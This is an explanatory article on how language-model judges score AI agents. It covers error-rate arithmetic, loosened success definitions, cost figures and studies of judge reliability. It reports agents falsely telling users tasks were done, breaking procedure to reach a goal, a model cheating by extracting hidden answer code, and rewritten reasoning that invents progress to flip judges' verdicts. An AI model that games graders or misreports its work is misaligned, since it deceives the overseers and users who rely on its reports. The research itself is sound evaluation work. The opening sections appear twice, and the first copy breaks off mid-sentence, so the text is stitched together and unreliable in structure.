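# Language-model judges and agent success rates: how the scores are gamed, how definitions of success loosen, and how cost figures mislead

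## What does a success rate mean when a language model does the grading?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Developers compare agents mainly by their success rates, the share of runs in which the agent did what the task required. For many tasks, a second language model, called a judge, now reads a record of each run and grades it. The reported success rate is then the share of runs that the judge passed, which can differ considerably from the share in which the agent did the task. The reported rate can also rise without any change to the agent.

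### A hotel search in sixteen steps

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training web agents, prints the full action sequence of a run on the travel site Orbitz. The task concerned the Legoland hotel in Carlsbad, California, with check-in on 30 October and check-out on 2 November. The agent started on a Bing page and went straight to Orbitz. It typed the hotel's name, picked a suggestion, opened the date picker, clicked forward four times to reach October, selected the two dates and submitted the search. It then narrowed the results to the right hotel and clicked on its card. At step 16 it stopped and answered that Orbitz showed the hotel as sold out for those nights.

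The record of such a run is called a trajectory. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) defines it as a sequence of steps, each consisting of an observation (usually a screenshot), the agent's written reasoning, and the action it took. In the first step of the Orbitz run, the agent observed the Bing page, wrote that the instructions called for working inside the named website, and issued a command to open the Orbitz address.

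A screenshot shows what the website displayed and an action shows which command the agent sent, but the reasoning is the agent's own account of what it was doing. Some formal definitions leave out the reasoning. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a trajectory as alternating screenshots and actions. Judges also differ in how much of the record they receive. In the paper's comparison, the WebVoyager benchmark's judge receives screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions, while WebJudge receives selected screenshots and the full list of actions but not the final answer.

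Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, its word for the trajectory, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Code, people and judges

If the evaluators control the website, they can check its database. A programmatic check is code that tests the final state or the answer directly; for a hotel booking, it would look for a reservation at the right property on the right dates. Awadallah and colleagues built six synthetic sites for this purpose, including an email client and a calendar. For tasks that change something, they save the database before and after the run and compute which rows differ. A language model then decides whether the changed rows match the task, so even this check is not purely programmatic.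 For tasks that look something up, they prepare a reference answer in advance.

Grading by code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer that takes a form the programmer did not expect. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because the grader required "96.124991…" and rejected "96.12". The score rose to 95% after bug fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software around the model). Programmatic checks are therefore not always accurate, and in this case their errors counted against the agent.

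Human graders handle unexpected answers much better, and evaluators generally use human verdicts to calibrate the other grading methods. But people are slow and expensive, and agent runs are hard to grade. Rosset and colleagues describe trajectories as long, visually rich and ambiguous, with failures that may appear only in one screenshot in the middle of a run. People also disagree with each other. Rosset and colleagues report human agreement of 89.3% on AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 trajectories labelled by experts.

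The Orbitz run shows why developers use language-model judges. Outsiders cannot query Orbitz's database, so their code cannot confirm what the site had available. Awadallah and colleagues give this as one reason fully programmatic verification may not be feasible on live websites. Other tasks, such as writing a good summary, have no formal criterion for success. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that a substantial fraction of agent work is of this type.

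Many benchmarks mix the methods. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that REAL-bench, a set of tasks on replicas of well-known websites, grades tasks that require an action by comparing the site's state before and after, and uses a judge for tasks that ask for information. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, grades nearly everything with code and uses a judge for two subjective goals. The reasons it gives are mostly practical: judges cost more than code, depend on access to a provider's API and add random variation to the score, while manual grading is the most faithful method but does not scale.

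A judge that reads screenshots of a terminal also has only partial evidence and must infer the rest, whereas code can inspect the application's state after the run, as *OpenComputer* (2026) points out. Developers therefore rely on judges most where wrong verdicts are hardest to catch.

### The arithmetic of a judged rate

Call the true success rate p. It is the share of runs that did the task under the stated definition of success. The judged success rate is the share of runs that the judge passes. Two further numbers connect them:

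- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs that the judge passes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the judge passes.

Every run that the judge passes is either a success or a failure. Successes make up a share p of all runs, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of them, which contributes p × TPR. Failures make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge passes a fraction FPR of those, which contributes (1 − p) × FPR. Adding the two gives

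judged rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the medical testing terms "sensitivity" for the TPR and "specificity" for 1 − FPR. The equation gives an expected value, so results from real batches of runs will vary around it.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of its runs and the judge passes 95% of successful runs. The table shows 100 runs under a stricter judge and a laxer one.

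| | FPR = 0.20 | FPR = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs that the judge passes (of 40) | 38 | 38 |
| Failed runs that the judge passes (of 60) | 12 | 27 |
| Judged success rate | 50% | 65% |
| Share of passed runs that really failed | 24% | 42% |

The score rises by 15 points even though the agent has not changed. These false positive rates are plausible. Rosset and colleagues, who were testing their own rival judge, measured rates of at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge.

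A reader who assumed the stricter judge was still in use would badly misread the 65%. Under that judge, an agent needs a true success rate of 60% to score 65% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65), so the reader would mistake the change of judge for a 20-point improvement in the agent.

The lax judge also understates real progress. The formula rearranges to FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so each point of true improvement adds only TPR − FPR points to the score. If the agent's true rate goes from 40% to 50%, the score rises by 7.5 points with the stricter judge and 5 with the laxer one. Scores are then both too high and too close together, which makes it harder to choose between two agents.

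A judge can also understate the success rate, because it rejects some runs that succeeded. When nearly all runs succeed, these wrong rejections outnumber the wrong acceptances. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two errors cancel at a true success rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The judged rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For the two judges in the table, the crossover is at 80% and 90%, so both overstate the success rate of a mediocre agent and understate only that of a very good one.

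Two cautions about p and the error rates. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements, which is a simplification given the 89.3% above. And a false positive rate belongs to a judge together with a particular collection of failures. One type of error in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) is a pass for a run that violated a specific constraint, such as a date or a quantity. I would expect—

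## What does a success rate mean when a language model does the grading?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. Developers compare agents mainly by their success rates, the share of runs in which an agent did what the task required. For many tasks, a second language model, called the judge, now reads a record of each run and decides whether it succeeded. The success rate is then the share of runs that the judge passed, which can differ a good deal from the share in which the agent did the task. It can also rise without any change to the agent.

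### A hotel search in sixteen steps

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training web agents, includes the full action sequence of a run on the travel site Orbitz. The task concerned a stay at the Legoland hotel in Carlsbad, California, from 30 October to 2 November. The agent went from a Bing page to Orbitz, entered the hotel's name and the dates, and submitted the search. It then narrowed the results to the right property and clicked on its card. At step 16 it stopped and answered that Orbitz showed the hotel as sold out for those nights.

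The record of such a run is called a trajectory. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) defines it as a sequence of steps, each containing an observation (usually a screenshot), the agent's written reasoning, and the action it took. At the first step of the Orbitz run, the agent saw the Bing page, wrote that the instructions called for working inside the named website, and issued a command to open the Orbitz address.

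The screenshots in an agent's record show what the website displayed and the actions show which commands the agent sent, but the reasoning is the agent's own account of what it was doing. Some formal definitions leave the reasoning out. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a trajectory as alternating screenshots and actions. Judges also receive different parts of the record. The WebVoyager benchmark's judge gets screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions, while WebJudge gets selected screenshots and the full list of actions but not the final answer.

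Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, its word for the trajectory, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

### Code, people and judges

Evaluators who control the website can look in its database. A programmatic check is code that tests the final state or the answer directly; for a hotel booking, it would look for a reservation with the right property and dates. Awadallah and colleagues built six synthetic sites that allow such checks, including an email client and a calendar. For tasks that change something, they save the database before and after the run and compute which rows differ. A language model then decides whether the changed rows match the task, so even this check is not purely code. For tasks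 that only look something up, they prepare a reference answer, or a query that produces it, in advance.

Grading with code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer that takes a form the grader's writer did not expect. Anthropic gives an example from CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research results. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, partly because a grader expected "96.124991…" and penalised "96.12". After bug fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software around the model), it scored 95%. Programmatic checks are therefore not always right, and in this case the errors counted against the agent.

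Human graders cope better with unexpected answers, and evaluators use their verdicts to calibrate judges. But people are slow and expensive, and agent runs are hard to grade because they are long, visually rich and ambiguous. A failure may appear only in one screenshot in the middle of a run. People also disagree. Rosset and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time in AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 trajectories with expert labels.

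Developers use a language-model judge when code cannot check the result, as in the Orbitz run. Outsiders cannot query Orbitz's database, so their code cannot confirm what the site had available. Awadallah and colleagues cite such inaccessible databases as one reason fully programmatic verification may not be feasible. Other tasks, such as writing a good market report, have no formal criterion for success. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put a substantial fraction of agent work in this class.

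Many benchmarks mix the methods. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that REAL-bench, a set of tasks on replicas of well-known websites, compares the state of the site before and after for tasks that require an action, and uses a judge for tasks that ask for information. *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, grades mainly with code and uses a judge for two subjective goals. It gives mostly practical reasons: judges cost more than code, depend on access to a provider's API and add random variation to the score, while manual grading is the most faithful method but does not scale.

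*OpenComputer* (2026) points out that a judge reading screenshots of a terminal sees only a small part of the evidence and must infer the rest, whereas code can inspect the state of the application after the run. So developers rely on judges most where a wrong verdict is hardest to catch.

### The arithmetic of a judged rate

Call the true success rate p. It is the share of runs that did the task under the stated definition of success. The judged success rate is the share of runs that the judge passes. Two further numbers connect them:

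- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful runs that the judge passes.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the judge passes.

Every run that the judge passes is either a success or a failure. Successes make up a share p of all runs, and the judge passes a fraction TPR of them, which contributes p × TPR. Failures make up the remaining 1 − p, and the judge passes a fraction FPR of those, which contributes (1 − p) × FPR. Adding the two gives

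judged rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive the same equation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using the terms sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (1 − FPR). The equation gives an expected value, so results from real batches of runs will scatter around it.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds in 40% of its runs and the judge passes 95% of successful runs. The table shows 100 runs under a stricter judge and a laxer one.

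| | FPR = 0.20 | FPR = 0.45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful runs that the judge passes (of 40) | 38 | 38 |
| Failed runs that the judge passes (of 60) | 12 | 27 |
| Judged success rate | 50% | 65% |
| Share of passed runs that really failed | 24% | 42% |

The score rises by 15 points even though the agent has not changed. These false positive rates are plausible. Rosset and colleagues, who were testing their own rival judge, measured at least 22% for WebJudge and at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge.

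Under the stricter judge, an agent needs a true success rate of 60% to score 65% (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.65). A reader who assumed that judge was still in use would therefore mistake the change of judge for a 20-point improvement in the agent.

The lax judge also understates real progress. The formula is equivalent to FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), so each point of true improvement adds only TPR − FPR points to the score. If the agent's true rate goes from 40% to 50%, its score rises by 7.5 points under the stricter judge and 5 under the laxer one. The laxer judge's scores are therefore too high and too close together, which makes it harder to choose between two agents.

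A judge passes some failed runs and rejects some successful ones. When nearly all runs succeed, the wrong rejections outnumber the wrong passes. Lee and colleagues calculate that the two errors cancel at a true success rate of FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). The judged rate is too high below that point and too low above it. For the two judges in the table, the crossover points are 80% and 90%, so both judges overstate the success rates of all but very good agents.

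An evaluator who knows both error rates can solve the formula for p, but the rates do not transfer reliably from one set of tasks to another. A judge's false positive rate depends on the failures it is grading. Some failures come down to a single click. In an example from *Gaming the Judge*, the task asked for a stay in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March, and the agent clicked 31 March. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) includes passing a run that violates a specific constraint, such as a date or a quantity, among its error types. A judge prone to this error will probably have a higher false positive rate on hotel bookings than on tasks where failure means an error page.

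Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Repeatedly selecting or training for a higher judged success rate favors a higher FPR as readily as a higher p. Ren and colleagues write that if the same judge drives a self-improving agent's updates and grades the final result, the agent will likely adapt to that judge's biases instead of the intended goal.

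### What can move the score besides the agent

A judge's errors can falsely raise a success rate. Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the rate can rise because the definition of success has changed or because the calculation includes a different set of runs.

A success rate depends on the definition of success. Under the wording of the Orbitz task, an accurate report that the hotel was sold out counted as success. The same sixteen steps would fail on a benchmark that required a reservation. Rosset and colleagues build this distinction into their judge, which returns two grades. The process score is the number of points earned on a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria) divided by the points available, and it does not penalise obstacles outside the agent's control, such as a sold-out hotel or a login wall. The outcome grade is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider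 the task done.

Process scores and outcome grades can disagree about the same run. Awadallah and colleagues describe an agent that had to find five early-application job listings in Madison, Wisconsin. It earned a process score of 0.94, well above the 0.8 they require for training data, but it failed on outcome because one of the five jobs was in Verona, Wisconsin. Both grades are defensible, and a developer who switched from reporting outcomes to process scores would see the success rate rise.

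Even the outcome question requires judgment about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users who asked for a table through the booking site Resy would accept one booked through OpenTable, unless they had ruled that out. They also assume that most would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6, but not the purchase of a warranty they never asked for. These choices are reasonable, but each one affects p.

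A success rate also depends on which runs are counted. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that serve users with different preferences, dropped 20 candidate tasks. Twelve were on live sites that blocked automated access or did not load, three were on a host that the evaluators could not reach, and the rest were duplicates or unsuitable. Those exclusions are reasonable, but dropping failed runs after the fact raises the success rate. The agent in the table succeeded in 40 of 100 runs. If 15 of its 60 failures came from blocked websites, dropping those runs would give 40 out of 85, or 47%.

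A success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are combined. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task, the chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42%, and the chance that at least one does is about 98%. Either measure is acceptable if it is labeled. Anthropic recommends the all-succeed measure where users need consistency and the at-least-one measure where a single success is enough.

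METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, found an extreme case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and the estimate from the same runs depended on how METR scored those attempts. It was about 11.3 hours when they counted as failures, which is METR's standard method, and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several informative long tasks then had no data. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

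### Cost and latency

Evaluators often track cost and latency (the time a run takes) on the same tasks as success. These figures should be read together because a cheaper agent is better only if it still does the task, and a lax judge can hide that it doesn't. Suppose the agent from the table costs $0.50 per run, and a cheaper one costs $0.30 but truly succeeds only 20% of the time. Under the judge with an FPR of 0.45, the cheaper agent scores 55% and the original scores 65%, so the cheaper agent costs less per judged success, at $0.55 compared with $0.77. But it costs more per true success, at $1.50 compared with $1.25.

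## How often do judges pass runs that failed?

Rosset and colleagues measured false positive rates of at least 22% and 45% for two web-agent judges. Other researchers' tests of judges on desktop software and customer service tasks found anything from almost perfect agreement with people to little better than guessing. These researchers graded ordinary agents and, apart from one small test, did not try to fool the judge. Much of the variation comes from differences in what they asked the judge and which failures they gave it.

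### Mistakes that a screenshot doesn't show

*OpenComputer* is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with code that inspects the application after the run. Its developers had human annotators, the code and a language-model judge grade finished runs on 120 tasks. The code and the judge used the same checklist. For each item, the judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to matter, then graded the item from screenshots of those steps. It could also request more screenshots.

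The code matched the human verdict on 113 of the 120 tasks (94%), and the judge matched it on 95 (79%). The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, 97.3% against 92.2%. Tasks in the benchmark have about seven items each, and a run succeeds only if it satisfies all of them. If errors were independent, a judge that is right on 92.2% of items would get all seven right on 57% of tasks. The judge's 79% was higher, probably because its errors clustered in particular tasks and because a mistake on one item doesn't change the verdict when the run has already failed on another.

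Many of the agents' mistakes are tiny on screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both words into one, which looks nearly right in a screenshot. An agent can also format the wrong selection or edit a field in a panel that is only partly visible. In terminal tasks, the error message that reveals the failure may have scrolled out of view.

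These results don't give a false positive rate, because *OpenComputer* reports how often the judge and the annotators agreed, and some of the 25 disagreements may be successful runs that the judge rejected. The comparison also favours code, because the developers had already excluded 17 tasks that code could not fully check. Code had difficulty telling, for example, whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

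The code did this well only after repairs, and an earlier version agreed with the annotators just 85.2% of the time. In the photo editor darktable, for example, that version looked for tags in the wrong database file and failed a run on four of ten criteria, although the run had met all ten. The developers' system found the bug by comparing the code's verdict with a language model's correct verdict.

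### A confident last message

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies what it calls false success, where the agent tells the user that it has finished but the database shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the database has no record of either.

The main data are 9,876 runs from the public leaderboard of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Code grades each run by comparing the final database with the required one, so the agent's wording doesn't affect the grade. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with a claim of success, 753 ended with an admission or a handover to a person, and the rest were ambiguous. Advani sorted them by searching each run's last message for typical phrases, and a hand check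 of 200 runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of cases. The share of failures that ended with a false claim of success was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The rate was close to half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated user can check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases.

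He then gave five judge models 295 runs, split about equally among false successes, true successes and admitted failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task, along with a confidence level, and Advani converted this answer into a suspicion score between 0 and 1. He summarised the scores with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true success, with ties counting half. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

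| Judge | Whole run | Last message removed | Whole run plus task specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.488 | 0.521 | 0.529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.576 | 0.640 | 0.632 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.530 | 0.534 | 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.573 | 0.551 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.478 | 0.554 | not tested |

The specification listed the actions the agent should have taken, which the agent did not know. Advani also tried giving the judge a checklist, asking it to go through the run turn by turn, and removing everything the agent wrote except its tool calls. No combination scored above 0.65. The judges all date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

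An AUROC covers every possible cut-off between passing and failing, so it does not translate directly into a false positive rate. For a rough estimate, suppose the suspicion scores of true and false successes follow bell curves of equal width. A judge with an AUROC of 0.64 that passes 95% of true successes would then also pass about 87% of false ones.

Advani attributes the poor scores largely to the agent's last message. A successful run usually ends with a confident statement, and an honest failure ends with an apology or a handover. Confidence is therefore a reasonable clue in general, but it doesn't help judges detect false successes, which end the same way as true ones. Consistent with this, three of the judges rated runs in which the agent admitted failure 0.27 to 0.36 points more suspicious than runs in which it made a confident claim, whatever the real outcome.

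A small rewriting test gives more direct evidence. GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. (*Gaming the Judge* tests rewritten reasoning in a similar way.)

The last message can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing it raised Sonnet's score only from 0.576 to 0.640 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Advani concludes that judges have the information they need but fail to use it. His evidence is that simple classifiers he trained on word frequencies reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks not in their training data.

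But those classifiers, unlike the judges, had been trained on labelled runs from the same domains. When Advani trained a classifier on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, it scored between 0.65 and 0.71, not far above the best judge. He also reports that a classifier finds 72% of false successes if people can review 10% of runs, against 13% for the best judge. These figures aren't comparable, because the precision and recall he gives imply that false successes were about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Reviewing 10% of the runs in the judge's test could have found at most 22% of the false successes there.

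A second experiment used AppWorld, a benchmark of personal apps, and its best AUROC was even lower, at 0.54. All 200 runs had failed, so the score is weak evidence about false positives. It measures how well judges could tell agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, using only a list of the calls each agent made to the apps. A judge that correctly marked every run as failed, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5.

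### Reaching the goal by breaking the rules

A run can also end with the right database and still be unacceptable because the agent broke the procedure on the way, for instance by skipping an authorisation step or inventing a policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. They tested three agents on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, and had GPT-5 review the runs.

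The reviewer received the company's policy, the reference information for the task and the full transcript. A successful run became a failure if the agent missed any one of six requirements, a step the paper calls gating. The agent had to follow the policy, describe it correctly, report data accurately, have done what it claimed to have done, respect the user's stated wishes and answer the user's direct questions.

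| Agent | Retail, before gating | Retail, after | Airline, before gating | Airline, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Gating removed 27% to 78% of the original successes, depending on the agent and the domain. On retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 ranked above Kimi-K2-Thinking before gating and below it afterwards.

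The drop from 0.79 to 0.58 reflects a stricter definition of success, so it isn't a judge's error rate. Code had passed those runs, mostly correctly under tau-bench's own definition, and the language model then applied the stricter one. Whether the stricter definition is better depends on the use. A company that handles refunds would not want an agent to execute disallowed actions, which was the most common type of violation for GPT-5. But the gate treats every violation as equally serious, so a run in which the agent does the right thing but describes a rule wrongly also no longer counts as a success. Advani points out that his false successes don't overlap with the corrupt successes, because only the corrupt successes had passed the database check.

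A few of the original passes were mistakes even under the looser definition. The simulated user sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent never carried it out, but the run could still pass by accident.

Cao and colleagues checked 150 of the reviewer's assessments by hand, chosen at random, and confirmed 134. They also checked all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed 124, or between 93.8% and 95.2% for each agent. Some of the false alarms occurred because GPT-5 treated equivalent terms, such as "forfeited" and "non-refundable", as different. Removing the false alarms would change each agent's gated airline score by less than two percentage points.

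The full check did not cover retail, so the 0.58 is based on the smaller random sample. The full check also covered only flagged runs, so the number of missed violations is unknown. This matters most for GPT-5, which was reviewing its own runs and lost the smallest share of its successes. If it judged its own runs too leniently, checking only the flagged ones would not reveal it.

### Studies that find high agreement

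*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) is much more positive about judges. They break each task into subgoals written as short notes, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and have GPT-4.1 decide from the record of the run whether the agent met each one. They run the judge several times and take the majority verdict.

To compare these verdicts with human labels, they use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

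kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance term is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept the same pass rate but chose which cases to pass at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With GPT-5 as the agent, kappa was 0.84 on airline tasks from tau2-bench and 0.92 on ToolSandbox, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as messaging and setting reminders.

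Across all four agents and both benchmarks, kappa ranged from 0.60 to 0.94. Each value comes from only 27 to 42 subgoals in about ten runs. With 42 subgoals, evenly split between passes and failures, changing one verdict would move kappa by about 0.05. The annotators could also mark a subgoal as ambiguous, and Chong and colleagues counted those cases as agreement, which raises kappa.

The two lowest values, 0.71 and 0.60, were for the agent that used GPT-4.1, the same model as the judge. The judge may have passed too many runs by its own model. The low values could also be an artefact, because GPT-4.1 was one of the stronger agents and kappa tends to fall when nearly every case is a success. The samples are too small to tell which explanation is right.

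### Why the results differ

Chong and colleagues and Advani both used airline tasks from tau2-bench, so the subject matter can't explain the whole difference. But they asked the judge quite different questions. One of Chong's subgoals was to cancel reservation K1NW8N, which a judge can check by looking for the cancellation in the log. To grade a whole run, the judge has to confirm every subgoal and notice any change that shouldn't be there. *OpenComputer* reports results for both kinds of question with the same judge and runs, and agreement falls from 92% on individual items to 79% on whole tasks.

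How often judges pass failed runs also depends on the kinds of failure in the sample. Advani tested whether judges could tell true successes from runs that ended with a false claim of success, which excludes the failures that are easy to spot. Chong's random samples presumably included some of those, such as runs in which the agent plainly got stuck or admitted defeat.

Judges also work from different evidence. The tool calls in Chong's logs record exactly what the agent requested, which a screenshot may not show. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) gives its judge, GPT-5 nano, the history of actions and the final web page. It also uses a language model during the run to decide whether the agent has completed each subgoal. If that model wrongly passes a subgoal, the reported subgoal completion rate rises and the agent moves on to the next step when it should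 have tried again.

Advani's best judge reached only 0.632 even with the full task specification, so better evidence doesn't guarantee a good verdict. A judge can also agree closely with people when both are wrong. If the annotators read the same logs as the judge, as they probably did in Chong's study, both can miss that a change never reached the database. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect such silent failures, but Advani's test can, because his labels come from the database.

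Finally, overall agreement can be high even if the judge passes most failed runs. Suppose people check 100 runs by hand and find that 80 succeeded. That share is realistic, since 82% of the tau2-bench runs in Advani's collection succeeded.

| | Run succeeded | Run failed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge passes | 78 | 12 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 78 + 8 = 86 of the 100 runs, but it passes 12 of the 20 failed runs, a false positive rate of 60%. Passing every run without reading it would give 80% agreement, only six points lower. Kappa makes the problem easier to see because it corrects for chance agreement. Chance agreement is 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46.

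If the same judge, with the same error rates, scores an agent that succeeds in only 40 of 100 runs, it passes 39 of the 40 successes and 36 of the 60 failures. Its agreement with people falls to 63%, whereas a developer who had validated it on the stronger agent would have expected 86%.

The false positive rate would have been the better number to report, but estimating it precisely would take more failed runs. Only 20 of the 100 checked runs failed, and with 12 of those wrongly passed, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 39% to 78%.

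## Can an agent's account of its work change the verdict?

Many judges read the agent's written reasoning along with its screenshots and actions. *Gaming the Judge* tests whether that reasoning can turn a failure into a pass when nothing else in the run changes.

The researchers first ran two agents on the same 50 booking, shopping and navigation tasks. Both used GPT-5 mini and the same browser software, and they differed only in their instructions on how to write about their work. One described problems plainly, such as a page that hadn't loaded properly or a button it couldn't find. The other wrote confidently and treated problems as minor. Their true success rates were nearly identical, but both judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, scored the confident agent well above the plain one. GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 points, and GPT-4o by 22.9 points.

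Confident wording probably doesn't explain all of that excess. On ordinary runs in the paper's main experiment, GPT-4o as judge passed 91.6% of successful runs and 29.2% of failed ones. A judge with those error rates would overstate the success rate of an agent that truly succeeds half the time by about 10 points, even if the agent wrote plainly. The sample is also small, since 20 points on 50 tasks is ten runs. An instruction to sound confident might also change what an agent does, as well as what it writes.

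### Rewriting only the reasoning

The main experiment removes that last problem. The researchers used 800 recorded runs on 659 web tasks. They took 300 of the runs from AgentRewardBench and collected the other 500 themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning in failed runs step by step but left the screenshots and actions unchanged. Nine models then judged the original and rewritten versions. A judge that relied on what happened in the run should have given both versions the same verdict.

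The judgment flip rate is the share of runs a judge rejected with the original reasoning that it passes with the rewritten reasoning. When the rewrite invented progress, GPT-4o's flip rate was 41.8%. GPT-4o had originally rejected 70.8% of the failed runs, so the flips amount to about 30% of all failed runs. Its false positive rate rose by slightly less, 27.3 percentage points, which implies that a few verdicts changed from pass to reject. Random variation between two readings would change verdicts in both directions, so it can't explain much of the rise.

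For an agent that truly succeeds 40% of the time, that rise would lift its success rate as judged by GPT-4o from 54% to about 71%, assuming GPT-4o's verdicts on successful runs stayed the same.

Rewriting the reasoning to make the agent sound more confident, without adding any claims, raised false positive rates by 5 to 10 points. Making it sound careful and methodical had a smaller effect. Inventing progress had the largest average effect, raising the rates by 20 to 30 points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V. In the Beppu hotel run, for example, the agent still clicked 31 March, but the rewritten reasoning included a claim that the website had confirmed 30 March, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict to a pass.

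Blaming invented website problems raised the false positive rate by 7.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for o4-mini. The o4-mini result is a relative increase of 117%, which sounds much worse than it is because the model started at 6.4%. Even after the increase, it passed about 14% of failed runs, half the rate of GPT-4o with the original reasoning. (The "up to 90%" in the paper's abstract is also a relative increase.)

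A judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was a poor guide to how well it resisted invented claims of progress. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o had nearly the same F1 scores, 0.855 and 0.850, but invented claims raised their false positive rates by 7.5 and 27 points, respectively. Their false positive rates without such claims, 15.6% and 29.2%, would have been a better guide.

Poor reading of images explains at most part of the effect. When GPT-4o received written captions instead of screenshots, invented progress still raised its false positive rate by 17.5 points.

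### When the account replaces the goal

If an agent invents a claim about a web page, the judge can check it against the screenshot. Task reinterpretation is harder to catch because everything the agent writes about the pages can be true. The rewritten reasoning presents the agent's actions as a sensible way to meet a slightly different and easier goal than the one the user set.

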